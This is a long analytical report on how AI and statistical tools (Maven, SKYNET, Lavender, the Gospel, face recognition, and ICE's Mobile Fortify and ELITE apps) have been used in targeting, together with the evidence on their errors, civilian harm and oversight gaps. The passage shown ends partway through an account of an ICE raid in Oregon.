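An outsider who wants to know whether software contributed to a civilian's death must first find out whether anyone used it. The case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, which Airwars investigated with The Independent, shows how hard that can be. Al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student in Iraq, died in February 2024 when a US strike hit a parked car a few metres from him. American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night. The same month, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that the military had used computer vision to identify where there might be threats, and Airwars reports that she was talking about those strikes. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi, and sent his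 family a letter of condolence.

When Airwars asked whether AI had caused the error, a military spokesperson replied that a comprehensive investigation had found no indication that anyone used AI in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The two statements are compatible only if "no indication" means that AI isn't mentioned in the file, which is weak evidence that it wasn't used when nobody was required to record its use. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and reports that none has examined the technology used to choose the target.

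Recording the use of AI in targeting should not be difficult. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. If that disclosure stayed attached to a target until approval, an investigator would at least know which strikes to examine.

Sometimes the software's role emerges years later. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, helicopters hit a vehicle about 300 metres from his compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), citing Manson's book, reports that Maven had detected the vehicle after human observers missed it, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. Barakat, a survivor, said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and he lost an arm. The military rejected his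 claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, the detector may have worked correctly, since there was a vehicle where it indicated one. The mistake would have been in deciding who was inside. Even an accurate error rate for vehicle detection would not include this case.

### The Somalia study

Shabibi's study for Airwars focuses mainly on Somalia, where Manson reports that the military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The study, which The Intercept also published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the Intercept version and gives the counts.

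| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The third row is deaths divided by strikes, and it shows that most of the increase in deaths came from the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the greater number of strikes, and 19 to the higher toll per strike.

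*Appendix A* (2023), part of a paper on the UCLA law school's Promise Institute site, lists news media, military statements, Amnesty International, freedom-of-information requests and Somali Twitter among Airwars' sources. It counts 329 likely American strikes, of which US Africa Command (AFRICOM) had claimed 245. About a quarter therefore rest on other evidence, and another country's forces may have carried out some of those. Monitoring also changed during the later period, when Airwars took over the records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in spring 2019. A nine-month review then raised the tally of reported civilian harm. The review went back to 2007, which should have helped to make the two periods more comparable, but events that few people reported at the time are hard to recover later.

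The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), could also be chance. If strikes were independent and the true rate had not changed, a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time.

A bigger problem is that the rules changed in the same year. In March 2017 President Trump made parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that this replaced the requirement of near certainty before a strike and had made "a huge difference" to civilian casualties. According to The Nation, AFRICOM could now attack anyone it considered a member of the insurgent group al-Shabab; previously, the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Fewer agencies had to vet each attack. The Intercept version acknowledges these changes and adds that lower-ranking commanders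 could approve strikes and that the military came to rely more on contractors.

The increase in strikes also began too early for Maven to explain all of it. Purkiss (2018) reported at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia together during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the previous year's number, and Maven arrived only in the last weeks of that year. The new rules took effect in March, so they covered the last eight or nine months of Shabibi's "before" period as well as all of his "after" period. Maven's arrival is therefore only one of the differences between the two periods.

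Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* summarises a separate investigation, which also used Airwars data, of 884 air operations. The investigation linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes and found that the largest share occurred in night attacks. A shift towards night attacks could raise civilian casualties whatever software the analysts were using.

Even with the rules held constant, people outside the military could not measure Maven's effect, because they do not know which of the 153 strikes involved it. If analysts used it in only 15 of them, a doubling of the error rate in those 15 would barely change the overall rate. A proper comparison would match strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, carried out in the same months and under the same rules. It would also need nearly 700 strikes of each kind to have a good chance of detecting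 a rise in the error rate from one in seven to one in five. The Intercept version concedes that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" as long as the Pentagon rarely discloses where it used AI.

Shabibi's claim is more modest than his headlines: he finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates say it does. That is a fair reply to Palantir, whose spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians. But the same figures can't show that Maven increased harm either. Maven may have reduced errors in individual strikes while the looser rules increased them, or it may have made them worse. Manson's sources give some reason to worry about the early models. Maven's integration lead told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and Bot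 Mutiny cites her figure of less than 30 per cent accuracy for the first models in new terrain. But the developers had first trained those models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so Somalia may have been one of the places where they did best.

### Official casualty figures

The military's own counts are also hard to use. According to documents that The Intercept (2020) obtained, AFRICOM tracked seven reports from the first half of 2019 alleging that American and allied attacks in Somalia had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. It acknowledged no civilian casualties there for the whole year. Some of the allegations may have been false, and allied forces may have caused some of the harm, but a researcher who relied on the official total would have concluded that there were no errors to investigate.

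Part of the gap comes from the standard of proof. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* relays an Al Jazeera report about 10 to 12 civilians who reportedly died near a southern Somali town in November 2025. AFRICOM confirmed strikes in the area but concluded that the evidence didn't show it was more likely than not responsible. It did not say whether it had interviewed witnesses. A UN-led monitoring network recorded 12 deaths there from ground fighting and air attacks combined, but couldn't establish from its data who had caused each one. Casualty counts will be too low if they exclude every such case and probably too high if they include them all.

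Less of this information now becomes public. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The Pentagon still publishes an annual report on civilian casualties, but government officials quoted in *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) called the latest one "sickening" and a "joke". Military Times, citing Politico, reported in March 2026 that Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

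## Leaked documents and insider accounts: SKYNET and Lavender

Armies publish little about how software singles out individual people, so the most detailed public accounts come from leaked documents and from insiders who talked to journalists. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used a program called SKYNET to search Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. Lavender is Israeli software that, according to officers who used it, rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Leaked slides give SKYNET's test results but show little of what analysts did with its scores. The officers who used Lavender described their work in detail but gave only one figure for its errors.

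### How SKYNET scored a phone

The CIA found Osama bin Laden partly by tracking a courier's phone, so the NSA had good reason to look for other couriers. The Intercept (2015) reported on two sets of slides that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked. The set with the test results, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), dates from June 2012.

SKYNET used metadata, which records who called whom, when, and through which phone mast, but not what they said. The records came from Pakistan's major phone companies and covered about 55 million "selectors", meaning anything that identifies a phone, such as its number or SIM card. To compare phones, the engineers described each one with 80 features. One was the number of different masts it had used, because couriers travelled more than most people.

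A companion set of slides, which The Intercept published the same day, lists other behaviour that interested the NSA. Analysts looked for phones that had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back within a month. They also looked for phones that only received calls, were often switched off, or kept changing SIM cards. They also considered overnight trips, airport visits and travelling companions. The American Civil Liberties Union's archive page *SKYNET* (2015) quotes the NSA's description of this as a search for "patterns of suspect activity".

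The engineers first averaged the known couriers' features and scored every other phone by how close its features were to that average. They got much better results from a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. Each tree classifies a phone through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether it used more than 40 masts in a month. The software builds each tree from a different random part of the data, so the tests differ from tree to tree. A phone's score depends on how many trees classify it as a courier's.

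### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

The engineers had only seven phones that they knew belonged to couriers. They trained the model on six of these and on 100,000 phones chosen at random, which they assumed did not belong to couriers, then checked whether it could find the seventh. They did this seven times, leaving out a different courier's phone each time.

The results depend on where the engineers set the cut-off. They chose one that made the model miss half of the couriers, then counted how many other phones it wrongly flagged. The table applies those rates to all 55 million phones. The last column assumes, for illustration, that 200 of those phones belonged to couriers.

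| Method | Other phones wrongly flagged | Number out of 55 million | Flagged phones that are couriers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average profile | 20% | 11,000,000 | 1 in 110,000 |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Random forest with extra training examples | 0.008% | 4,400 | 1 in 45 |

This is the base-rate problem. When a system searches for something very rare, even a tiny error rate produces far more false positives than true positives. At the 0.008 per cent rate, half of the flagged phones would have belonged to couriers only if there were about 8,800 courier phones in Pakistan. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), a paper on air passenger screening, argues that mass surveillance can't avoid this problem however accurate it becomes, and that lawyers and the public should understand the problem better.

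Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, point out that a false-positive rate of 0.008 per cent would be exceptionally good for a spam filter, where a mistake loses somebody an email. They describe the 99,000 as people, but the slides count phone identities. Someone who used three SIM cards could appear three times, so the number of people would be lower. Analysts also didn't have to examine every phone above the cut-off. If they examined only the top 500, they would never reach most of the false positives.

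### Weaknesses in the test

Both error rates are uncertain because they are based on so few cases. A rate of 0.008 per cent in a test on 100,000 phones means eight false alarms, and chance alone makes any total from about 2,000 to 9,000 plausible across the country. The share of couriers found is even less certain, since finding four out of seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 20 and 90 per cent.

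Hosni and Vulpiani see a high risk of overfitting, which happens when a model learns accidental details of its training examples. A random forest can come close to memorising the phones it trains on. The slides don't make clear whether the engineers used the same 100,000 random phones for training and testing. If they did, the model had already learned to classify those phones as innocent, and the measured false alarm rate will be too low.

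The seven couriers may not have been independent either. When the engineers grouped phones by all 80 features, the courier phones mostly ended up together. Couriers may behave distinctively, or some of the phones may have belonged to the same person or to people who travelled together. In the second case, finding the missing phone was easier than finding a stranger's.

The way the engineers chose the extra training examples created another problem. They searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the phone numbers, and kept the ones with "interesting" travel patterns. This trained the model to find the kind of travel that analysts already considered suspicious. The false alarm rate fell, but another measure, which gives more credit for ranking the missing couriers near the very top, got slightly worse.

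The engineers also ran the model on all 55 million phones, where they didn't know the right answers, and counted how many of the top-scoring phones the NSA was already monitoring. In the ACLU's more legible copy of the slides, the top 500 contained 21 such phones, when a random choice would have contained fewer than one. The engineers took this as a sign that they were on the right track, and it does show that the scores weren't random. But nobody knew how many of the other 479 phones belonged to couriers, and the 21 under surveillance didn't necessarily belong to couriers either. The Intercept found members of Pakistan's spy agency among the top results, and one entry that read only "Sikh Extremist".

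### Why a journalist scored like a courier

Among phones that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score "probably" belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and listed Al Jazeera as his employer. Zaidan denied belonging to either group.

Zaidan's reporting could explain his score. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received taped messages from him. To meet militants, a reporter has to travel to the towns where they live and back. He may wait for them to call him, and switch off his phone on the way to a meeting. Even if the metadata were accurate and the random forest worked as designed, Zaidan's score would still be high, because the features described what the phone did and not why its owner was travelling. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds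 to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan called journalists "some sort of go-between" for parties that aren't talking to each other.

In one sense the model succeeded, because it was supposed to find people who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders, and it found a man who did meet them and receive their tapes. Hosni and Vulpiani point out that Zaidan was "linked" to al-Qaeda as a reporter, which is entirely different from working for its goals, and they doubt that any classifier could infer the difference. For that reason, the slide should not have called him a "member".

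The label may not have come from SKYNET. Zaidan already had a number in the US government's database of suspected terrorists, so The Intercept concluded that officials had probably opened a file on him earlier. The engineers could then take the watch-list entry as confirmation of the score, and watch-list readers could do the reverse. If both were based on his contacts with militants, this would count the same evidence twice. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) objected that the NSA was treating ordinary newsgathering as evidence of terrorism.

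Better evidence was available in bin Laden's letters, which American forces had taken from his house in 2011, a year before the date on the slide. In them, he discussed what to tell Zaidan about a planned documentary and worried that somebody might be tracking journalists without their knowledge. He was clearly writing about an outsider whom al-Qaeda found useful. An analyst with access to the letters could have questioned the word "member" without knowing anything about random forests.

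### Leads or targets?

The story became much better known in 2016, when a widely read article suggested that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. In the February blog post *Bureaucratic Agency*, Gerwitz (2016) called the headline sensationalist and preferred a Guardian piece that described the NSA's approach as fairly normal.

The slides give this reply some support. The courier models are one item in a list of more than a dozen kinds of analysis. Later slides include a "human in the loop" to evaluate the results, and instructions for analysts to look for regular meeting places, shared contacts and people who swap handsets. Killing a courier on sight would also be odd, since he might lead to the people whose messages he carries. The findings in the June 2012 slides are described as preliminary.

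Still, phone data played a part in drone strikes. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". The same year The Intercept reported, in a passage that Statewatch's *USA* reproduces, that electronic surveillance was the main way of locating people for strikes. But using a phone to find someone officials have already decided to kill is different from choosing that person by a score. No public document shows that the United States carried out a strike on a SKYNET score alone. A lawsuit didn't settle the matter, because a judge accepted the government's claim of state secrets. The NSA didn't answer when SPYSCAPE asked, for *SKYNET*, whether the agency still used the program.

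### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to +972 Magazine and its sister publication, Local Call. All six had served in the war that followed Hamas's 7 October 2023 attack on Israel and had worked with AI systems that produced targets. The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces most of the resulting report.

According to the officers, Lavender drew on surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. Developers trained it on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it then looked for people with similar characteristics. Almost everyone received a rating from 1 to 100. The report's examples of these characteristics come from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant,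 changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book doesn't mention Lavender by name, so it is weaker evidence for the exact inputs than for the general method.

Officers had to choose the threshold rating at which a person became a target. Lavender marked about 37,000 people at its peak, but a senior officer identified in the report as B. said that this number changed all the time with the threshold. On days with too few targets, he said, the army attacked people with lower ratings. When the army used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

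About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct. The officers said the army then approved general use of the lists. If the 10 per cent error rate held for all 37,000 targets, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. If the sample was 300, sampling error alone means the number could plausibly be between about 2,400 and 5,000.

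Lavender's 10 per cent is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, while SKYNET's 0.18 per cent is the share of innocent phones that the model flagged, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If Lavender wrongly flagged 3,700 out of roughly 2.3 million people, its false alarm rate was about 0.16 per cent, almost the same as SKYNET's. Lavender's list was still far more accurate because militants were much more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan.

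The sample check also has problems that a larger sample wouldn't solve. It tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer might count as affiliated without belonging to its military wing. A source who had worked with the data scientists said the training data included civil defence workers and staff of the Hamas-run security ministry. He thought this made Lavender more likely to pick out civilians with similar communication patterns. A check at one threshold also can't establish the error rate at a lower threshold, where errors would probably be more common.

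### Twenty seconds per target

The officers said they didn't have to examine the intelligence behind a rating or find out why Lavender had chosen someone. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and dealt with dozens a day. He checked only that the person was a man, usually by listening to a voice, because Hamas's military wing had no women. This check could catch some errors, but it couldn't show that Lavender had flagged a man by mistake.

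At 20 seconds per target, one officer could approve all 37,000 targets in about 206 hours. If each had taken an hour, the work would have needed roughly 20 people working full-time for a year.

B. said most of the errors involved phones. A Hamas member might give his phone to his son, his older brother or someone he hardly knew, and the army would then bomb the new owner at home. Lavender also confused people who had the same name and nickname. These are failures of entity resolution, and the war made them more common because people lost their phones or lent them to relatives. If Lavender did treat frequent changes of phone as a sign of militancy, these wartime changes would have raised innocent people's ratings while making them harder to identify.

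Other software, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered his family's home. Two of the officers said the army allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. The military denies setting such limits by category and says it assesses each strike separately. If the officers are right, one wrong phone record could lead the army to kill a family with no connection to Hamas.

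Some of the officers defended the system. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and added that everyone there had lost people on 7 October. Another argued that checking every junior militant would have taken more time and staff than a war allows. Officers who argue this way accept a known share of errors in exchange for speed, so their case depends on the 10 per cent figure being right.

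The experiment with Israeli personnel that found no automation bias doesn't contradict this testimony. Its participants were free to judge the evidence, whereas the officers said the army had more or less told them to treat Lavender's output as an order.

### The Gospel

Israel's other well-known system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings and other structures as targets. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, and that the military credited the Gospel with finding combatants and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. According to The Conversation, however, a former intelligence officer described the system as "a mass assassination factory".

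A building stays in one place, so an analyst can compare the Gospel's suggestion with recent images and see whether trucks come and go. The images may not reveal a tunnel, a command room or who is asleep upstairs, but somebody investigating a wrong building would at least start with a fixed address. A photograph doesn't show whether a man belongs to an armed group, and he can move away or give up his phone while his record stays the same.

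### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of this account. The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It added that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definitions. A spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended the software a few days later (UPI, 2024).

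The military set out its position at greater length in a June 2024 statement, which it was still updating in October 2026. The IDF (2024) says that a person's presence in the database can't be the only reason to identify him as a target. An analyst makes the identification, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. An analyst using the Gospel must examine the sources behind a suggestion. The IDF claims that both tools make analysis more precise and reduce errors, but the statement doesn't include an error rate, the number of rejected suggestions or the average time per check.

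In much of the disagreement, the military describes what its procedures require and the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of a war, so both accounts could be accurate. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, finds that the military doesn't seem to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The military told the Guardian that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is a terrorist. This contradicts the officers' account, because a rating from 1 to 100 is such a prediction. A lecture from 2023 supports the officers. In footage that +972 Magazine obtained, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. This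 is better evidence than an anonymous interview because he was a serving officer speaking about his own work before the controversy began. He could have meant a system other than Lavender, but his description would still contradict what the military told the Guardian.

### What the slides and the testimony can prove

NSA engineers wrote the SKYNET slides for colleagues, with no reason to impress or alarm the public. The slides are therefore strong evidence of what the engineers built, how they tested it and which results they were proud of, although the engineers may have been promoting their project inside the agency. Slides from June 2012 can't show whether the model went into regular use, or what happened to the 479 people near the top of the list whom nobody was yet monitoring.

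The Israeli officers could describe what the slides leave out, such as orders, habits, pressure from above and recurring mistakes. Six first-hand accounts are enough to take seriously, especially since some of the officers defended what they had done. The accounts are much less useful for estimating error rates, because B. could know that mix-ups over phones were common but could hardly count the ones he never discovered.

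Their accounts are also not all consistent. They said automatic use was approved about two weeks into the war, but an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two before the army stopped it to save bombs. Another said everyone on Lavender's list went into the tracking software some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. So it is hard to say how many strikes came from Lavender's list, and the figure of 3,700 wrong names is not an estimate of how many people were killed by mistake.

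Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets* explains that all six officers spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham, who shared their accounts with the Guardian before publication. Abraham's report and the Guardian's therefore rely on the same interviews, and the number of newspapers that carried the story adds little corroboration. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully test the claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders.

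### What an operator could have learned about one wrong flag

An NSA analyst who doubted Zaidan's score could have compared the phone's features with those of the seven couriers. With access to the model, she could also have removed the trips to Peshawar and run it again to see how far the score fell. This would have shown which behaviour mattered, but with many trees in the forest it would not have produced one simple reason. She would still have needed to find out why he travelled, and the most likely explanation was his work for the employer named on the slide. She should also have asked about the word "probably", because it meant the agency wasn't certain whose phone it was.

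The most common mistake with Lavender may have been the easiest to catch. Officers who listened to a voice to make sure it was a man's could have compared it with an older recording of the suspect, if there was one, or asked when anyone last confirmed who was using the phone. Either check would have taken longer than 20 seconds, but neither would have required knowing how Lavender calculated its ratings.

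A civil defence worker's high rating would have been harder to understand. An officer might have seen that the man often called people on Hamas's payroll, and found nothing wrong with the data or the link to his phone. The error would have come from the training examples, in which somebody had labelled people like him as operatives. Only the developers could have known this, and someone who worked with them did. To correct it, the army would have had to define "Hamas operative" and retrain the system.

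## Reports of wrong biometric matches in Gaza and in US immigration enforcement

Many of Lavender's reported errors came from phones that had passed to someone else. Face recognition doesn't depend on who has a phone, but there is evidence from both Gaza and the United States, some of it sworn testimony, that it has also connected people with the wrong file. Israeli forces have used it in Gaza to pick out wanted people, and agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use it on American streets.

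### How a face search works

A neural network converts the face in a photograph into a template, a list of numbers that should be much the same for any two pictures of one person. The software compares this template with every template in the database and scores how similar the two are. Records that score above a threshold count as matches, and the software returns them as a candidate list with the names and other details they contain.

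A high score means only that the network produced similar templates for two faces. The numbers in a template don't correspond to nameable features, such as the width of a nose, so an operator can't use them to explain the score.

The number of false matches grows with the database:

expected false matches = records searched × false-match rate

Suppose the software wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people. A search for a man who is not in a database of 10 million records would produce about 10 false matches. At an airport gate, where the search might cover only the 300 passengers on a flight, the same software would produce a false match for about one in 3,300 people who are not on the flight.

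The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software from many companies and reports error rates for whole searches. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page by Neurotechnology, one of those companies, defines these rates. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return at least one candidate scoring above the threshold. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return the person searched for. One type of test sets the threshold to limit false positives to 0.3 per cent of searches.

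To stay within 0.3 per cent on 12 million records, software can wrongly match no more than about one in 4 billion pairs of strangers. The table shows the expected number of false matches at this rate and at one in a million when the person searched for is not in the records. It assumes that every comparison is equally likely to go wrong.

| Records searched | One in a million | One in 4 billion |
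|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.0003 | less than 0.0000001 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.0025 |
| 200 million | 200 | 0.05 |

Nathan Freed Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Democracy Now! in January 2026 that ICE's app searches more than 200 million photos. In a search that large, even at the stricter rate, about one in 20 people whose photos aren't in the database would get a false match. The real figure could be lower if the agency uses a higher threshold or if many of the photos show the same people, or higher because relatives look more alike than strangers do.

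NIST also tests an investigation mode that has no threshold. Every search in this mode returns a candidate, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*, so a search for someone who is not in the database always returns the wrong person. That may be acceptable for a detective with a week to check a lead, but it is much riskier for an agent who has stopped someone on the street.

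### Test images and field images

NEC, the Japanese company whose technology ICE's app uses, has done very well in these tests. NEC's *NIST Validation* reports that in 2022, with false positives limited to 0.1 per cent of searches, the software missed 0.17 per cent of people when it compared mugshots with other mugshots, and 1.2 per cent when webcam pictures were involved. In 2025 NEC had the best result on a database of 12 million mugshots, with an error rate of 0.07 per cent. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a competitor, says it came first on a database of that size in the latest round, so the best rate is probably lower now. It also claims to have cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry.

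None of these figures measures error rates in street use. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes the low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. For a later edition, NIST (2021) removed some images that didn't belong in the test, including profile views, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the person. Every algorithm missed fewer people after the removal. An agent's phone can easily capture a face in profile or a stranger's face in the background.

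With poor images, the software will mostly fail to find anyone if the match threshold stays high. A wrong name becomes more likely when the software returns the nearest candidate even if the score is below the threshold, or when someone lowers the threshold to get more results.

### Checkpoints in Gaza

On 19 November 2023 the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha walked through an Israeli military checkpoint on Gaza's central highway. *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (Frenkel, 2024), a New York Times investigation, reports that he was asked to step out of the crowd within minutes. He put down his three-year-old son and sat in front of a military jeep. Soldiers took him away for interrogation and allegedly beat him.

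According to Israel Hayom (2024), several Israeli intelligence sources told the Times anonymously that the software had mistakenly matched a civilian's face to a list of wanted people. He was trying to get to Egypt. The Times also found that the army had increasingly used the programme to look for anyone with possible links to Hamas or other groups, and that the programme sometimes wrongly implicated civilians. Frenkel told Marketplace that she had spoken to intelligence officers, military officials and soldiers, and that the government had not publicly acknowledged the programme. People inside the military had little reason to invent a mistake like this, so their account is good evidence that such errors happened, though not of how often they happened.

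The Jerusalem Post's *IDF enhances wartime surveillance, deploys facial recognition in Gaza* describes two tools. The army uploaded pictures of known people to Google Photos, a consumer photo storage service, and used its search function to identify faces. It also used software from Corsight, an Israeli company, to find faces in crowds and grainy drone footage. Corsight says its software needs to see less than half of a face, and its president has claimed that the software works in darkness and from extreme angles. NIST attributes its low error rates to almost the opposite conditions, so a good score on mugshots would do little to support these claims.

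"Mistakenly matched" could describe different errors in Abu Toha's case. The software may have made a computational error by matching his face to another man's photograph. Or the data may have been wrong, and the software correctly matched him to his own photograph on a list where it didn't belong. An investigator could probably tell which by looking at the photograph in the matched record, but the army hasn't published it.

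It is also unclear why nobody caught the error sooner. Four days after Abu Toha's arrest, the UN's humanitarian office reported that displaced people had to show their identity cards and undergo what appeared to be a face scan. If soldiers also had his card, they could have compared the name on it with the name in the wanted person's record. That check would have caught the error if he had been mistaken for another man, but not if the error was in a record under his own name.

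A later legal analysis from the Lieber Institute cites the research group Forensic Architecture, which has documented an expansion of face recognition in Gaza. It also cites whistleblowers who said the systems had flagged civilians as wanted militants and led to wrongful arrests. Some of these whistleblowers may be the people who spoke to the Times, so their accounts are not necessarily independent confirmation.

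### Mobile Fortify

ICE began using its app, Mobile Fortify, on 20 May 2025. The app can photograph faces, fingerprints and identity documents, according to *Mobile Fortify*, its entry in the 2025 AI inventory of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department. It sends the images to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another DHS agency, which runs the matching software and returns possible matches with biographical details.

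Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* describes a privacy threshold analysis, a screening document that ICE and CBP completed before the launch. According to the analysis, the app first searches for the face in the Traveler Verification Service, which CBP ordinarily uses when people enter or leave the country. If that finds no match, the agent can take fingerprints with the phone's camera and search another database. Because the app can report that it found nobody, it presumably has a match threshold. But if it returns a wrong face match, the agent may not be prompted to take the fingerprints that could have exposed the error.

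ICE states in the inventory that it did not train, test or evaluate the models. NEC supplies the technology to CBP, and ICE has no direct contract with the company. An ICE investigator who wanted to know why the app had returned a wrong name would therefore need CBP's records, and possibly NEC's help.

When DHS published the inventory in January 2026, ICE had been using the app in the field for about eight months. The inventory also listed the app's pre-deployment testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training, appeal process and fail-safe as still "in progress". Members of the House homeland security committee had already complained that agents were using the app during beta testing, according to 404 Media's *Congress Pushes DHS for Details on ICE’s New Facial Recognition App*.

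Government rules required agencies to stop using high-impact AI that still lacked these safeguards on 3 April. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS published an update only in July, with most of the missing sections filled in, but doesn't mention Mobile Fortify in its account of the changes. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported in June that ICE planned to give a face recognition app for checking immigration status to potentially more than a thousand other agencies.

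### ELITE

While Mobile Fortify identifies someone an agent has already stopped, ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) helps agents decide where to look. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed that this Palantir tool puts potential deportation targets on a map, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* says the score uses data from the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies. EFF, a digital rights group, points out that the department's data include records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. According to Particle.news' *Guide and Deposition Link ICE Raids to ELITE Targeting App*, a summary of the guide, the score runs from 0 to 100 and agents can select several people at once by drawing a shape on the map.

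A high score could mean that most addresses with that score are correct, or only that several databases agree. Their agreement may be weak evidence if one agency copied the address from another, because the same information is then counted twice. The score also covers only the address. In a hypothetical case, there is an 80 per cent chance that a man lives in a building, a 90 per cent chance that his immigration record is up to date, and a 70 per cent chance that he is the person driving his car. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 50 per cent.

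The official description is narrower. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, another inventory entry, describes the AI as commercial language models that extract addresses from criminal records and warrants. DHS decided that ELITE was not high-impact, because the models only produce cleaned-up addresses and officers check them before acting. The entry doesn't mention the map or the confidence score. DHS may have left them out because it regards them as ordinary software, but a wrong score could still send agents to the wrong address. Neither DHS nor Palantir answered when Fortune asked how ICE uses the tool, according to *ICE allegedly uses Palantir tool tracking Medicaid data* (2026).

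### A raid in Oregon

The most detailed evidence about both tools comes from a federal lawsuit over arrests in Oregon in late 2025. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes the testimony and Judge Mustafa Kasubhai's February 2026 opinion. One officer called ELITE "kind of like Google Maps". The tool marked people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean any previous contact with the immigration authorities and could include people who had since become citizens. A witness said that, "generally speaking", its leads were "not accurate".

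In the town of Woodburn, agents went to an apartment complex that one of them called "target rich". They read out number plates at random to a colleague, who looked them up. A man got into a white van, and the plate lookup showed that its registered owner was on a target list. The agents followed the van without confirming who was driving.

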